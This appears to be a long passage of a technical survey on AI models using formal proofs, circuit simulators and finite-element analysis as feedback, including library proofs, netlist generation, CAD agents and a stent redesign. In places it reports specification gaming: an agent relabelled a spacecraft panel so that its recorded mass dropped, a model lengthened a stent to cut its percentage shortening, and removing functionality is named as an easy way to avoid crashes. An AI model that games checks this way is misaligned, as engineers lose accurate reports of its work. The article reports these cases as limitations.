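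The check that takes the least computation covers only the form of the specification. Vempaty and colleagues' software checks in under ten milliseconds whether a postcondition exists and uses a term from the specification. It rejects programs with no postcondition, but would accept a postcondition whose term is always true.

A stronger method turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on examples. For `Sort` with input [2, 1, 2], the postcondition should accept [1, 2, 2] and reject []. The ordering rule alone accepts both, so the test shows that it is too weak. However, someone has to choose a wrong output that the weak rule accepts. If the only wrong output tested were the unsorted list, the ordering rule would reject it and seem adequate. Preconditions need the opposite test, which checks that they allow valid inputs.

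VeriContest combines a postcondition test of this kind with a check on the precondition. Vempaty and colleagues applied its full set of checks to the 1,316 VCG programs that had passed both Dafny and the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) passed all of them. The rest presumably failed because of their specifications, since the programs had already passed the other stages. A weak specification does less harm when the program is correct, but it will not catch a mistake in the next version.

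If a trusted statement already exists, a proof can replace the examples as a check on the model's statement. Brandfonbrener and colleagues let the model state its own theorems, then added a hidden theorem with the intended statement and tried to prove it from the model's version. This step failed if the model had proved something weaker. But for list reversal, one of the two hidden theorems in their published appendix is an empty stub marked "TODO", so any statement from the model would have passed that check.

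Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system. Their firm sells verification, but the figures above support their claim.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reused open-source projects' existing tests instead of writing specifications. Anthropic announced the results in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds software random data to find crashes. Each project supplies a *fuzz harness*, a short program that passes the data to the library.

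*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives an outside account of the method. Software compiles the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design, and adds checks that turn memory errors into crashes. The software then combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem stating that the program never crashes. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.

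If Claude found a bug, it patched the library, and the software generated a new theorem about the patched version. The easiest way to stop a program from crashing is to remove functionality, so the scoring penalised patches and gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected. People could also audit a log of every patch.

The project produced proofs for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and the proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing is unlikely to find because only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger them.

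Each theorem covers every input under 64 MB, but only for a program with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. It guarantees that the program exits normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions. Some harnesses also compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original, so their proofs also guarantee that the two match. Even this is a weak specification by itself, because a compressor that changes nothing would satisfy it. Claude found no proof for some harnesses, and Anthropic published the specifications for those harnesses so that others could try.

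The proofs apply to compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Dafny users do have to trust theirs, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) warns that a compiler error can silently invalidate what the verifier proved. But every proof depends on something it doesn't cover. After agents built a compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct, a tester ran it 105 million times and found no memory errors in the program itself. The tester did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, as quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026).

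RISC-V is also much less common than x86, the design in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 30, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof of how one complete x86 program behaves under Linux, so the approach isn't tied to RISC-V, though Leip notes that x86 is harder to model.

Lim and colleagues' main objection is that a harness usually calls a library in one fixed way. They illustrate this with a small invented library that opens a block of data, copies out as many bytes as the caller asks for, and remembers its position. By mistake, it compares each request with the size of the whole block instead of with what remains. The harness opens a block, reads once and closes it. This is always safe, so the theorem about the harness is true, but a program that uses the same library to read 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte block will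 run 16 bytes past the end.

They then examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, the harnesses called 22.1% of the functions each library offers to other programs. For cJSON, a widely used data-format library, they called only 6.5%. The researchers had agents write broader harnesses that turn the input into any permitted sequence of calls, which raised the average to 89.3%.

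These broader harnesses are harder to verify because a proof has to cover sequences of any length, which requires an invariant, as with `Sum`. For the small library, the invariant would be that the position never passes the end of the block, which the faulty comparison fails to ensure. Real libraries need invariants about large, linked structures in memory, stated for compiled code. Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as open challenges, without proofs, and report that running them as ordinary fuzz tests has already revealed new bugs.

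## Circuits and mechanical parts: cheap checks before simulation

Engineers usually know what a design must achieve before they start, so a simulator can test the design before anyone builds it. But the simulator usually needs the whole design.

### Half a circuit

A *netlist* lists the components of a circuit and the points they connect. This one halves a voltage:

```
V1 in  0   10
R1 in  out 1k
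R2 out 0   1k
```

`V1` is a 10-volt supply between the point `in` and ground, which has the name `0`. `R1` and `R2` are resistors of 1,000 ohms. The current that reaches `out` through `R1` must leave through `R2`, so the voltage *v* at `out` satisfies

$$\frac{10 - v}{1000} = \frac{v}{1000}, \qquad v = 5.$$

A circuit simulator sets up such an equation for every point and solves them all together. Transistors make the equations nonlinear, so the simulator starts from a guess at the voltages and corrects it until it settles. ngspice, a free simulator in the widely used SPICE family, stops when each voltage changes by less than 0.1% or one microvolt, whichever is larger. From these voltages it can compute how the circuit responds to signals at different frequencies or behaves over time.

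Without its last line, the netlist breaks ngspice's rule that every point needs at least two connections. If the simulator ignored the rule, no current would flow and `out` would be at 10 volts. With both resistors and a third of the same size from `out` to ground, `out` would be at 3.3 volts. Each new component can change every voltage in the circuit, so a measurement on a draft is a poor guide to the finished design.

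Unlike a netlist, a Python function runs in order from its first line. If `first_unique` stops after its third line, `for ch in s:`, the system can add `pass` and run it. The trace shows an empty `seen` and then each character in turn. Whatever the model writes next, the finished function will still begin with an empty `seen` and the first character. The lines of a netlist can come in almost any order, so the first half of the file could hold any half of the circuit.

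Mechanical parts have the same problem. A finite-element simulation divides a part into small elements and, in the simplest case, solves

$$K u = f$$

where *f* contains the forces on the part, *K* its stiffness and *u* the resulting movements, from which the program computes the stresses. Half a bracket may lack the face that carries the load. If it lacks its supports, nothing holds it in place and the equations have no unique solution. Even when a draft can be simulated, a rib added later may change the stress everywhere else.

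### Checking connections and completing drafts

Software can still check how the components of an unfinished circuit connect. *AnalogToBi* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained decoding. After the model outputs a component, it must output one of that component's pins and then the point that pin connects to. It can stop only when every pin has a connection and no internal point is loose.

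Of the circuits the model generated, 97.8% converted to a netlist without errors, though this does not show that they worked. The rules alone raised the share from 53.6% to 61.8%, and also telling the model what type of circuit to write raised it to 97.8%.

To get physical measurements earlier, a system can complete a draft and simulate the result, as Lavon and colleagues did with Python. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLORE*, applied this to power converters, circuits that change one voltage into another. A small model trained on such circuits completes each draft, and ngspice measures the ratio *v* of output to input voltage and the efficiency *e*. If the targets are *v*\* and *e*\*, the score is

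$$r = 0.5\,\max(0,\, 1 - |v - v^*|) + 0.5\,\max(0,\, 1 - |e - e^*|).$$

The search works much like VerMCTS, but it uses these scores instead of the verifier's results and also favours drafts to which the model gives a high probability. It doesn't branch where the model gives one token a probability of at least 99%, because most of these tokens only keep the notation valid. This avoids 24% to 48% of the branching steps.

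On 100 demanding targets for six-component circuits, the model came within 0.01 of both target values for 12% of them with a single attempt. Sampling up to 100 circuits and keeping the best raised this to 33%, and guided search reached 65% with the same number of circuits. On randomly chosen targets the gap was smaller, with 84% for guided search and 70% for sampling. With a model trained on larger circuits, guided search solved 16% of targets with nine components and none with ten, a size absent from the training data.

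Simulations averaged about four seconds when the system could reuse earlier results and ten when it couldn't. A failed Python task involved about 10,000 runs, and that many simulations would take about 11 hours at four seconds each.

### SAFTAC: a netlist, then sizes, then a simulation

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SAFTAC*, train a model to write complete netlists for analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals instead of zeros and ones. The model chooses the components and connections but leaves their sizes as symbols. Each netlist then goes through three stages:

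1. A topology check looks for faults such as an unused input or a transistor with both ends of its current path at the same point.
2. An optimiser searches for component sizes. It simulates some sizes, fits a statistical model to the results and uses that model to choose which sizes to try next. This method is called Bayesian optimisation.
3. The system compares the best simulated results with the targets, such as gain, bandwidth and power consumption.

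The topology check needs no simulation, while the optimiser has to simulate the same circuit repeatedly. The reward during training is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the netlist fails the topology check} \\ 1 & \text{if the design meets every target} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To obtain enough tasks, Huang and colleagues sized 114 existing circuits in many ways and used the simulated results as targets. This gave 8,626 tasks, each with at least one known solution. SQL benchmarks also start from a known answer, but here any circuit that meets the targets counts as correct.

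The reward does not measure how close a design came to meeting its targets. In one example, an amplifier needed a gain above 4.64, a bandwidth above 54.1 megahertz and power use below 4.62 milliwatts. The design reached a gain of 5.15 and used 2.71 milliwatts, but its bandwidth was 51.1 megahertz, or 5.5% too low. It would receive a reward of 0, the same as an amplifier that missed all three targets.

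A separate training task supplies the missing information as text. The model receives a failed netlist, the measured values and a short diagnosis, and writes a corrected version. The amplifier had an unnecessary capacitor at its output, which slowed it down. The optimiser could shrink this capacitor but not remove it, so the correction was to delete one line of the netlist.

Huang and colleagues first taught Qwen3-8B to describe circuits, fill in missing components and imitate corrections written by a stronger model. They then trained it with the reward on both new designs and corrections, and tested it on 64 tasks for each of five circuit types.

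| Model | First design meets all targets | After one revision | Share of failed designs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 27.4% | 28.7% | 2% |
| SAFTAC | 71.4% | 78.2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 66.9% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.5% | 70.4% | 33% |

(The last column follows from the other two.)

Training greatly improved the small model's first designs and its ability to use feedback. But the two general models repaired a larger share of their failures, perhaps because those failures were easier to fix. The test tasks are probably close to the training tasks. All 635 tasks for one circuit type, the passive mixer, come from six netlists. On circuit types left out of training, SAFTAC's results varied widely. After one revision it solved 41.4% of tasks for active mixers, up from 1.6% before training, but only 3.1% for one type of differential amplifier.

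Huang and colleagues also tried partial credit, replacing the 0-or-1 reward with the share of targets met. This lowered the score for first designs from 71.4% to 61.8%. The amplifier above would score two thirds under that reward, and a model can reliably earn such scores without ever meeting the hardest target. The experiment doesn't rule out a reward based on distance from the target, like the one in EXPLORE, because counting targets gives the same score to a bandwidth 5% too low and one 90% too low.

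The early checks prevent the most simulation runs when the model is weak. They rejected 26% of the first designs from Qwen3-32B, a larger model without this training, but 4% of SAFTAC's. Another 23% of SAFTAC's designs passed the early checks and produced valid measurements but missed a target.

### Mechanical parts with stress reports

In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a computer-aided design (CAD) program that builds a three-dimensional part. The agent writes in Python using CadQuery, a library for building solid shapes, and labels the faces that carry loads or supports. One program divides the finished shape into a mesh of small elements, and another, CalculiX, runs the finite-element simulation.

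Their benchmark, Hephaestus-CCX, has 50 written briefs, 20 for single parts and 30 for assemblies. Software checks each requirement. One brief asks for the frame of an off-road vehicle, with these requirements among others:

| Requirement | Limit | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Outer diameter of the main tubes | Exactly 25.4 mm | Geometry |
| Highest stress in the tubes | At most 246.7 megapascals | Simulation |
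| Movement at the driver's helmet | At most 25 mm | Simulation |
| Load at which the frame buckles | At least 1.5 times the specified load | Simulation |

These limits act as tests, and the agent knows them from the start, unlike a system that has to guess what a librarian meant. They also cover more than a typical software test. One test of `first_unique` checks a single string, while the stress limit applies to every tube under several loads. But the limits don't test loads that the brief omits, and simulator errors can let a bad design pass.

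*Execution-Grounded Agents* uses similar tests for scientific code, which can run without errors and still violate physical constraints. Feedback from checks on the numbers and constraints raised Llama 3.1 70B's pass rate on 50 tasks from 58% to 84%.

Son and colleagues ran four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each at two reasoning settings. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement in its brief, and one did after one stress report and a revision. The average share of requirements met rose by 13.4 points, but individual settings ranged from a loss of 1.3 to a gain of 30.9. Higher reasoning settings did not consistently help. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

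The agents could also get two kinds of help before the simulation. One was a structured plan, or *blueprint*, which fixes dimensions, connecting faces and load paths before the agent writes any CAD code. The other was a set of 21 images of the finished shape, including close-ups and see-through views. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of feedback added to the share of requirements met:

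| Feedback | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | +0.3 | +3.9 |
| 21 images | +6.3 | −0.3 (highest setting only) |
| One stress report and a revision | +17.4 | +9.0 |

(The last row combines the published results for single parts and assemblies.)

The stress report seems the most useful, but part of the gain may come from the second attempt that came with it, because the agent was not also tested on a second attempt without a report.

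In the longest run, GPT-5.5 had up to ten attempts per brief. It met 60.5% of requirements on average and met every requirement in nine of the 50 briefs. With one revision and no blueprint, the same model had met 38.8%. The time per brief rose from about 10 minutes to 68.

Besides allowing more attempts, the longer run used blueprints and added the images at the second attempt. Until the sixth attempt, the stress reports mostly listed which requirements had passed or failed. Later reports also gave the size of each miss and the load or face involved, and scores then jumped. This fits the Python result that detailed traces helped more than final values. But Son and colleagues introduced the more detailed reports partway through a single run, so they can't separate the effect of the added detail from that of the extra attempts. They also did not repeat the runs to measure random variation.

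### Nine designs that passed

In the nine successful designs, the agent made the kinds of repair an engineer would hope for. It replaced a slender steel column with a braced, four-post box, which carried the load within the weight limit. It also turned a robot arm into a hollow beam and removed excess weight from a protective frame for a human-powered vehicle.

Two other designs passed after the agent simplified shapes that were hard to mesh. For one of them, a projectile launcher, the agent replaced the detailed parts with a single solid body. Son and colleagues call this body a "surrogate", and its passing doesn't show that a detailed launcher would be strong enough.

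A spacecraft panel met its strength requirements, but its recorded mass was far too high, at about 70 kilograms per square metre. The agent kept the panel's outline and described it as a lightweight layered panel, which reduced the figure to 4.2. Images of the outside would not have revealed this error.

The remaining three designs, an artificial leg and two building structures, already met nearly all the physical requirements. They mostly needed labels, because the checker could not find quantities such as mass under the names it expected. A third of the complete passes therefore depended mainly on fixing labels. Catching such errors is useful, but software could do it without a stress simulation.

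### Faults in the design and faults in the simulation

A Python error usually points to something wrong in the program. A failed simulation can also come from the mesh, the solver or the chosen sizes:

| Failure | Likely fault in the design | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit equations have no unique solution | Part of the circuit has no path to ground | Rounding errors while the solver was searching |
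| The solver doesn't settle on an answer | Wrong connection or component value | A circuit with positive feedback needs suitable starting voltages |
| The circuit misses a target after sizing | Unsuitable arrangement of components | The optimiser missed a good combination of sizes |
| The part can't be meshed | Gaps or overlapping surfaces | Details too fine for the mesh settings |
| A requirement has no measured value | Missing part or face | Wrong label |

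When a simulation fails, the circuit design is the first thing to check. According to ngspice's manual, when a solver fails to settle on steady voltages, the usual cause is a mistake in the connections, component values or component models. SIMetrix's *Singular Matrix Errors*, a help page for another simulator, likewise attributes most cases of equations without a unique solution to the circuit. It also describes a setting that makes the solver start differently, for cases where the circuit seems correct. An automatic system could try this setting first and ask the model to revise the netlist only if the error remains.

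It is harder to tell a poor arrangement of components from poorly chosen sizes. SAFTAC's correction prompt describes a transistor in the wrong operating state after sizing as an almost certain sign of a structural fault. This is reasonable only if the optimiser searched well and had a wide enough range of sizes. Otherwise the model may change a sound circuit, and during training a correct netlist may receive a reward of 0.

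One published repair suggests that the range of allowed transistor sizes can matter. A current mirror, a circuit that copies a current at a fixed ratio, reached a ratio of 7.68 instead of 9. The model added a transistor connected to the same three points as an existing one, and after new sizing the ratio was 9.00. Two transistors connected this way act much like one wider transistor, so a wider range of sizes might have fixed the ratio without changing the netlist.

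## A stent redesigned with fifteen simulations

The circuits in the previous section took seconds to simulate. Many engineering parts take hours, so a design study is limited to a few dozen results. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to redesign a magnesium stent using at most fifteen simulations, each taking about two hours.

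A stent is a small metal scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A doctor inserts it folded around a balloon, then inflates the balloon to stretch the stent until it presses against the vessel wall. The stent in this example has five rings of zigzag struts, joined by eight links. Each ring has twelve bends, called *crowns*, where most of the stretching happens. The stent is made of magnesium, which dissolves in the body over time but tolerates less stretching than the metals in permanent stents, so the aim was to lower the strain in the crowns.

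The score, *Q*, is the 90th percentile of the 60 crown strains, so only six crowns exceed it. The new stent also had to stay as wide inside as the original, use no more metal and shorten no more as it expanded, within small tolerances. The limit on shortening is in millimetres because, in early trials, the model twice made the stent longer, which lowers its shortening as a percentage without improving anything.

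### Results under the names the model edits

The model writes a short text file that sets values in a CAD model. Some values apply to the whole stent, such as the width of the struts and the length of the straight legs between crowns. Others apply to one crown or link. Each crown can also have up to six smooth bumps that add or remove metal at its edges, and each bump has four values (edge, position, width and height). With 60 crowns, the bumps account for 60 × 6 × 4 = 1,440 of the roughly 1,650 values.

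The model can first have software check the file without using up a simulation. The software applies the geometric rules, builds the solid shape and reports measures such as the volume of metal. The model then submits up to three designs at once, with its reasons and a predicted result for each. It receives all the results together before it proposes the next round, and can run its own Python code on the detailed data.

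A Python trace is useful because it refers to the lines that the model edits. A finite-element program reports strains for about 37,000 small elements, whose numbers don't appear in the design file. Every design also gets a new mesh, so the same number refers to a different spot the next time. Starostina and colleagues therefore group the elements by crown and name each crown by its ring and its angle around the tube. If the results show a high strain at crown (2, 150°), the model can change that crown's entry in the design file.

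As with line numbers, the cause may be elsewhere. For example, the simulation holds the stent at three fixed points that a real stent doesn't have, and this artificially strains the six crowns next to them. Names that describe the part help a model recognise such effects. In one early trial, GPT-6 Astra received the same numbers under neutral names such as `p1`, and it moved a link away from one of these crowns. The new design was no better and shortened by 66% more.

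How engineers divide up what a model can edit also affects the results. Nie and colleagues had a model improve machine-learning programs that started either as one function or as several. Starting with several functions gave the best result on one task, while starting with a single function gave the best result on another.

### A third less strain

In its first round, GPT-6 Astra tried three different ideas:

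| Design | Main change | Predicted *Q* | Simulated *Q* | Limit it broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.160 | None |
| 1 | Longer legs | 0.146 | 0.136 | Inner diameter 0.06 mm too small |
| 2 | Wider crown tips, shorter legs | 0.148 | 0.167 | Shortening 0.07 mm too large |
| 3 | Bumps that move metal within each crown | 0.141 | 0.121 | Shortening 0.08 mm too large |

Design 3 had some diameter to spare but shortened too much, while design 1 had the opposite problem. The later designs combined the two ideas by keeping the bumps and lengthening the legs. The thirteenth design reached a *Q* of 0.1085, 32% below the original, and met every limit, though its inner diameter did so by only 0.003 mm. Rebuilding and remeshing the same design can change *Q* by up to about 0.004, far less than the improvement of 0.052. The model calls cost $19.

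The model set 1,263 of the 1,650 values at least once, mostly by giving whole groups of crowns the same shape. Such a design takes 27 to 40 values if each shape is written only once. A classical optimiser could search that few values more easily than 1,650, but someone would first have to choose the groups.

For comparison, Starostina and colleagues ran Tosca, a commercial program that improves a part by moving points on the surface of its mesh (about 17,600 here). With the same original design and number of simulations, it had lowered *Q* by 10% by its third simulation and lowered it no further. However, Tosca was minimising the highest stress on the surfaces it could move, not *Q*. That stress kept falling, to 39% below its starting value, while strain built up in fixed areas around the links and supports. Tosca also ran without the limits on diameter and shortening. Two set-ups closer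 to the real task did worse, but Starostina and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might get better results from the program.

Tosca did better when it started from a better design. In an early trial, GPT-6 Astra had proposed thinner struts of uniform width in a single reply, and this change lowered *Q* by 7.5%. Starting from that design, Tosca lowered *Q* by another 14%, to 20% below the original. Tosca refined the shape well but couldn't change proportions such as the length of the legs.

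All these figures come from a simplified simulation that leaves out *crimping*, the step in which a machine squeezes the stent onto the balloon. An independent, more detailed simulation of the whole procedure, including damage to the metal, was run on one of the model's earlier designs but not on the final one. That earlier design had lowered *Q* by about 25% in the simplified simulation. In the detailed one, its crowns were 14% less strained than the original's, and its most damaged spot had 63% less damage at full expansion. However, a larger share of its metal (8.6%, up from 7.0%) passed the point at which small voids start to join up, and crimping took about 16% more force.

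### Problems with fewer values

Starostina and colleagues also set up two smaller problems, where other methods could compete. The percentages show how far each method lowered the strain or stress it was meant to reduce:

| Problem | Values | Time per simulation | Language models | Bayesian optimisation | Tosca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crown | 4 | 1–2 minutes | 10–22% | 9–15% | – |
| Plate with a hole | Up to 26 | Under a second | 27–47% | 27% | 36% |
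| Stent | About 1,650 | 2 hours | 32% | – | 10% |

The first row covers only the nine language-model sessions that used all twelve of their simulations. Ten others ended early, mostly because they reached a spending limit, and gained at most 6%. Before running the classical methods, the researchers decided to count a language model as better if it beat the median Bayesian result in at least two of its three sessions. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro did, which suggests that a good classical optimiser is hard to beat with four values and twelve simulations, though GPT-6 Astra had just one session and so could not meet the criterion.

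The plate is Tosca's own demonstration problem, and language models beat Tosca on it in nine of twelve runs. The Bayesian optimiser could change only the hole's height and width, so it could produce only ellipses, whereas the models could add bumps. This restriction probably explains much of the gap. On the stent, a person would have to narrow the options even more, because a search that first tests every value separately needs about 1,650 simulations before it can start improving the design.

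### Shuffled results

GPT-6 Astra could have produced a good redesign without using the simulation results, because it may have learned from engineering texts that narrow crown tips concentrate strain. In one early trial, Starostina and colleagues left out the table of crown strains, and the model proposed the same kind of change as it did with the table, but about half as large. Its first idea therefore seems to have come from prior knowledge.

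To test whether later decisions depended on the results, the researchers replayed the recorded conversation up to the end of a round and then altered what the model saw. They shuffled the strains among crowns of the same kind, so the strains for crown (2, 150°) might appear under crown (3, 150°). The detailed data moved with the strains, so the model couldn't discover the swap by plotting that data. Overall results such as *Q*, the diameter and the shortening stayed the same.

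At each of two points in the run, the researchers gave two continuations the real results and two the shuffled ones, for eight continuations in all. Each ended with the model's next designs, which the software built but did not simulate.

In the first test, which began after the first round, the model had to name the three crowns it expected to be most strained in each new design. This gave 18 predictions with real results and 18 with shuffled ones.

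| Results shown to the model | Predictions among the five crowns that were really most strained | Predictions among the five that the shuffled table showed as most strained |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 of 18 | – |
| Shuffled | 1 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

Eighteen random guesses would hit any given five of the 60 crowns about 1.5 times on average. The model was clearly using the table, but it could have made these predictions by copying the highest entries. The design changes would be better evidence, but they did not differ between the two versions in this round. The model mostly responded to problems such as excessive shortening, which the shuffle had not altered. The researchers had predicted this.

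The second test began just before the best design, when the model had started to adjust individual crowns. With the real results, the model targeted the most strained crowns in both continuations. In one, it widened crowns according to their strain, and in the other, it lengthened three of the five most strained. With the shuffled results, it did not target those crowns in either continuation.

However, the model mainly changed settings for the whole stent, shortening the legs and in one case widening the struts, instead of simply reinforcing the crowns that the shuffled table pointed to. It followed the false positions only in two smaller decisions: where to use up spare diameter and, in one continuation, which of the linked crowns to strengthen. The experiment doesn't show why, but the model may have noticed that the new table contradicted the real results of earlier rounds, which were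 still in the conversation, and become cautious about single crowns.

The control is decent evidence that the model used the strains to choose which crowns to change, but it shows much less about how far the feedback contributed to the 32% improvement. Three quarters of that improvement came from the first round, when the model had seen only the original stent's results, and the single-crown corrections of the last two rounds changed *Q* by less than the noise. To measure the feedback's effect, the researchers would have to shuffle the original stent's results too, let the model finish the redesign and simulate the resulting stent. Two continuations per version are also too few for statistical analysis.

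Biologists have run the same control on a larger scale, with models that choose which genes to test next. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) found that shuffling the results made no difference to models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which found an average of 29.3 relevant genes with real results, 20.4 with no results and 18.4 with shuffled ones. Real results hardly helped the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 (21.8 compared with 20.1), possibly in part because almost half the genes it proposed were not in the set it could choose from.

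*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) likewise reports that every language model tested did worse without experimental outcomes. But *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) found no detectable advantage of repeated feedback over one initial recommendation. In that study, replacing a diagnostic report with a single score also made almost no difference, whereas detailed traces clearly helped in Python. Current models can evidently use experimental results, but they gain more on some tasks than on others.

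### Five days to check every line

Lavon and colleagues' Python method runs several continuations after each line. If a design file has 20 lines and a system simulates three candidates for each, the simulations take

$$20 \times 3 \times 2\ \text{hours} = 120\ \text{hours}.$$

One pass through the file would take 120 hours, while the stent study's whole simulation budget was 15 × 2 = 30 hours. Running three simulations at once would cut the 120 hours to 40, but this requires three software licences. Starostina et al. share their licences with colleagues and could rarely run even two simulations at once. The Python method can also start again under up to 144 guided settings, which at 120 hours each would take almost two years.

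Unfinished drafts are less of a problem for stents than for circuits. Any crown that the file doesn't mention takes the shared shape, so half a design file still describes a complete stent. Simulating it may give misleading results, though, because a change to one crown often makes sense only together with changes to others. GPT-6 Astra simulated only finished designs. Between its six rounds, it used 14 free checks and 16 Python programs of its own.

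### Faster approximations

Guidance on every line would need a much faster check. One option is a coarser simulation that leaves out some of the physics. The two-hour stent model is already one of these. The detailed simulation takes at least 17 hours, which would increase 120 hours of simulation to at least 1,020. The danger with a coarse model is that a design may do well only because of the physics left out.

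*LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses a language model to judge where a coarse simulation is likely to be least accurate, and a few accurate simulations to determine how far to trust that judgement. Between runs that need a lot of compute, the agent in *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (2026) can use a lighter calculation that includes only dark matter.

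Engineers can also train a neural network to imitate the simulator. *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems* (2026) describes a network that predicts the effects of a high-speed impact on copper in about 10 milliseconds, while the full simulation takes 30 minutes. At that speed, 60 checks take less than a second. But training the network took 1,024 full simulations for a design with only four values. Running that many stent simulations would take 85 days, and a design with 1,650 values would probably need far more. A learned model is therefore worth the effort mainly when people will use it for many similar designs.

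### The effect of every value at once

Engineers can also get more information from each simulation. A *sensitivity* is the rate at which a result changes when one design value changes slightly. Measuring sensitivities by trial takes an extra simulation for each value, which would total 3,300 hours for the stent. The *adjoint method* finds all of them with about as much computation as one more simulation.

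For a simple part, the simulation solves *Ku* = *f* for the movements *u*, as in the previous section. Suppose the result of interest is *J* = *g*ᵀ*u*, such as the movement of one point. The method solves one more set of equations with the same stiffness matrix:

$$K^{T}\lambda = g.$$

If the forces don't depend on the design, the sensitivity to each value *mᵢ* is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial m_i} = -\lambda^{T}\,\frac{\partial K}{\partial m_i}\,u.$$

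(This follows from differentiating *Ku* = *f* and multiplying by *λ*ᵀ.) The slow steps are solving for *u* and *λ*, and the computer does each only once. The remaining multiplication is quick, even for 1,650 values.

For example, two springs hang end to end and carry a load of 10 newtons. The upper spring has a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre and the lower one 2, so they stretch by 10 mm and 5 mm, and the bottom end moves 15 mm. To find *λ*, we repeat the calculation with a load of 1 newton, which gives stretches of 1 and 0.5. The sensitivities are −1 × 10 = −10 for the upper spring and −0.5 × 5 = −2.5 for the lower. Stiffening the upper spring slightly therefore reduces the movement four times as much as stiffening the lower one by the same amount.

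Permanent deformation, as in the stent, complicates this because the result depends on the whole loading history. *A comparative study of calibration techniques for finite strain elastoplasticity* (2025) explains that the adjoint calculation can start only after the simulation has finished and needs the stored history of every step. Even so, *Elastoplastic inherent strain-based topology optimization for residual stress reduction* (2026) reports that the calculation takes the same order of computation as the simulation itself and gives sensitivities that agree well with direct trials. *MechFoundry* (2026) combines the adjoint calculation with automatic differentiation, software that computes derivatives of other code, to get all the sensitivities in one backward pass.

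Ordinary program execution has nothing comparable. An error message can identify one faulty line, but it can't rank every possible edit by its effect. Removing `not` from `first_unique` is also all-or-nothing, so the output has no rate of change with respect to that edit.

However, sensitivities hold only for small changes, so they are better for refining a shape than for finding new proportions. Starostina and colleagues also note that no off-the-shelf software calculates them for the stent. The calculation would have to track how changing each CAD value affects the mesh, the permanent deformation and the contact with the balloon.

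### Language models and classical optimisers

Faster simulators allow comparisons with many more runs. Buonanno, Fabozzi and Valenti (2026), in *AutoEnergyDesign*, had three Claude models design a building's energy system, choosing and sizing eight technologies to minimise costs over 25 years. Over ten runs each, the models came within 1% of the best design after a median of 18 to 27.5 simulations. Of three classical methods, only a simple evolutionary search got that close, and it took a median of 192 simulations. The researchers add that an exact solver would be a better choice for problems that can be written as linear equations.

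In October 2026, Song, Michalek and McComb (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Optimization for Simulation-Based Redesign*, examined which part of the search to give to a language model. The task was to adapt the battery pack of an electric car to a new requirement, with 20 simulations per attempt. The design had five values, namely the battery chemistry, the thickness of an electrode and three numbers for the arrangement of the cells. The model could take one of three roles:

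- In a *warm start*, the model proposes three designs and a classical optimiser continues from them.
- In *variable fixing*, the model decides which values of the old design to keep, and the optimiser searches over the rest.
- In *ReAct*, the model reads the result of each simulation and proposes every design itself.

Variable fixing worked well when the pack had to charge faster, which required only a thinner electrode. It found a design that met all the requirements in 72% of runs, compared with 35% for classical optimisers that started from the old design. But when the car needed a larger battery, the best design changed four of the five values, and variable fixing succeeded in only 27% of runs. Classical optimisers did better even from random starting points (37%). If the model kept a value that had to change, the optimiser could not find a valid design.

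Warm starts and ReAct were more reliable. Across the study's 12,400 runs, the methods with a language model found a valid design within four simulations in 39% of runs. The classical optimisers needed 20 simulations to reach the same share. Model size mattered most for ReAct, where the model makes every decision. Most runs of every method failed at the hardest task, fitting the battery into a narrower space, but the largest of the three models, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, succeeded in 82% to 86% of its ReAct runs.

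A battery simulation took about 6.5 seconds, while a ReAct run needed several hundred seconds of model time, so the language model was the slow part. When a simulation takes two hours, it becomes the slow part instead, and extra model time is worthwhile if it saves even one simulation.

### What people still had to set up

The model in the stent study could change only the values that Starostina and colleagues had given it, and every new part needs its own set of values. The model can help extend the set. After an early session, it generated a request for smoother ways to reinforce the crowns, and the researchers added the bumps. At the end of the final run, it generated a request to set the width of the legs separately, which Tosca had been able to do.

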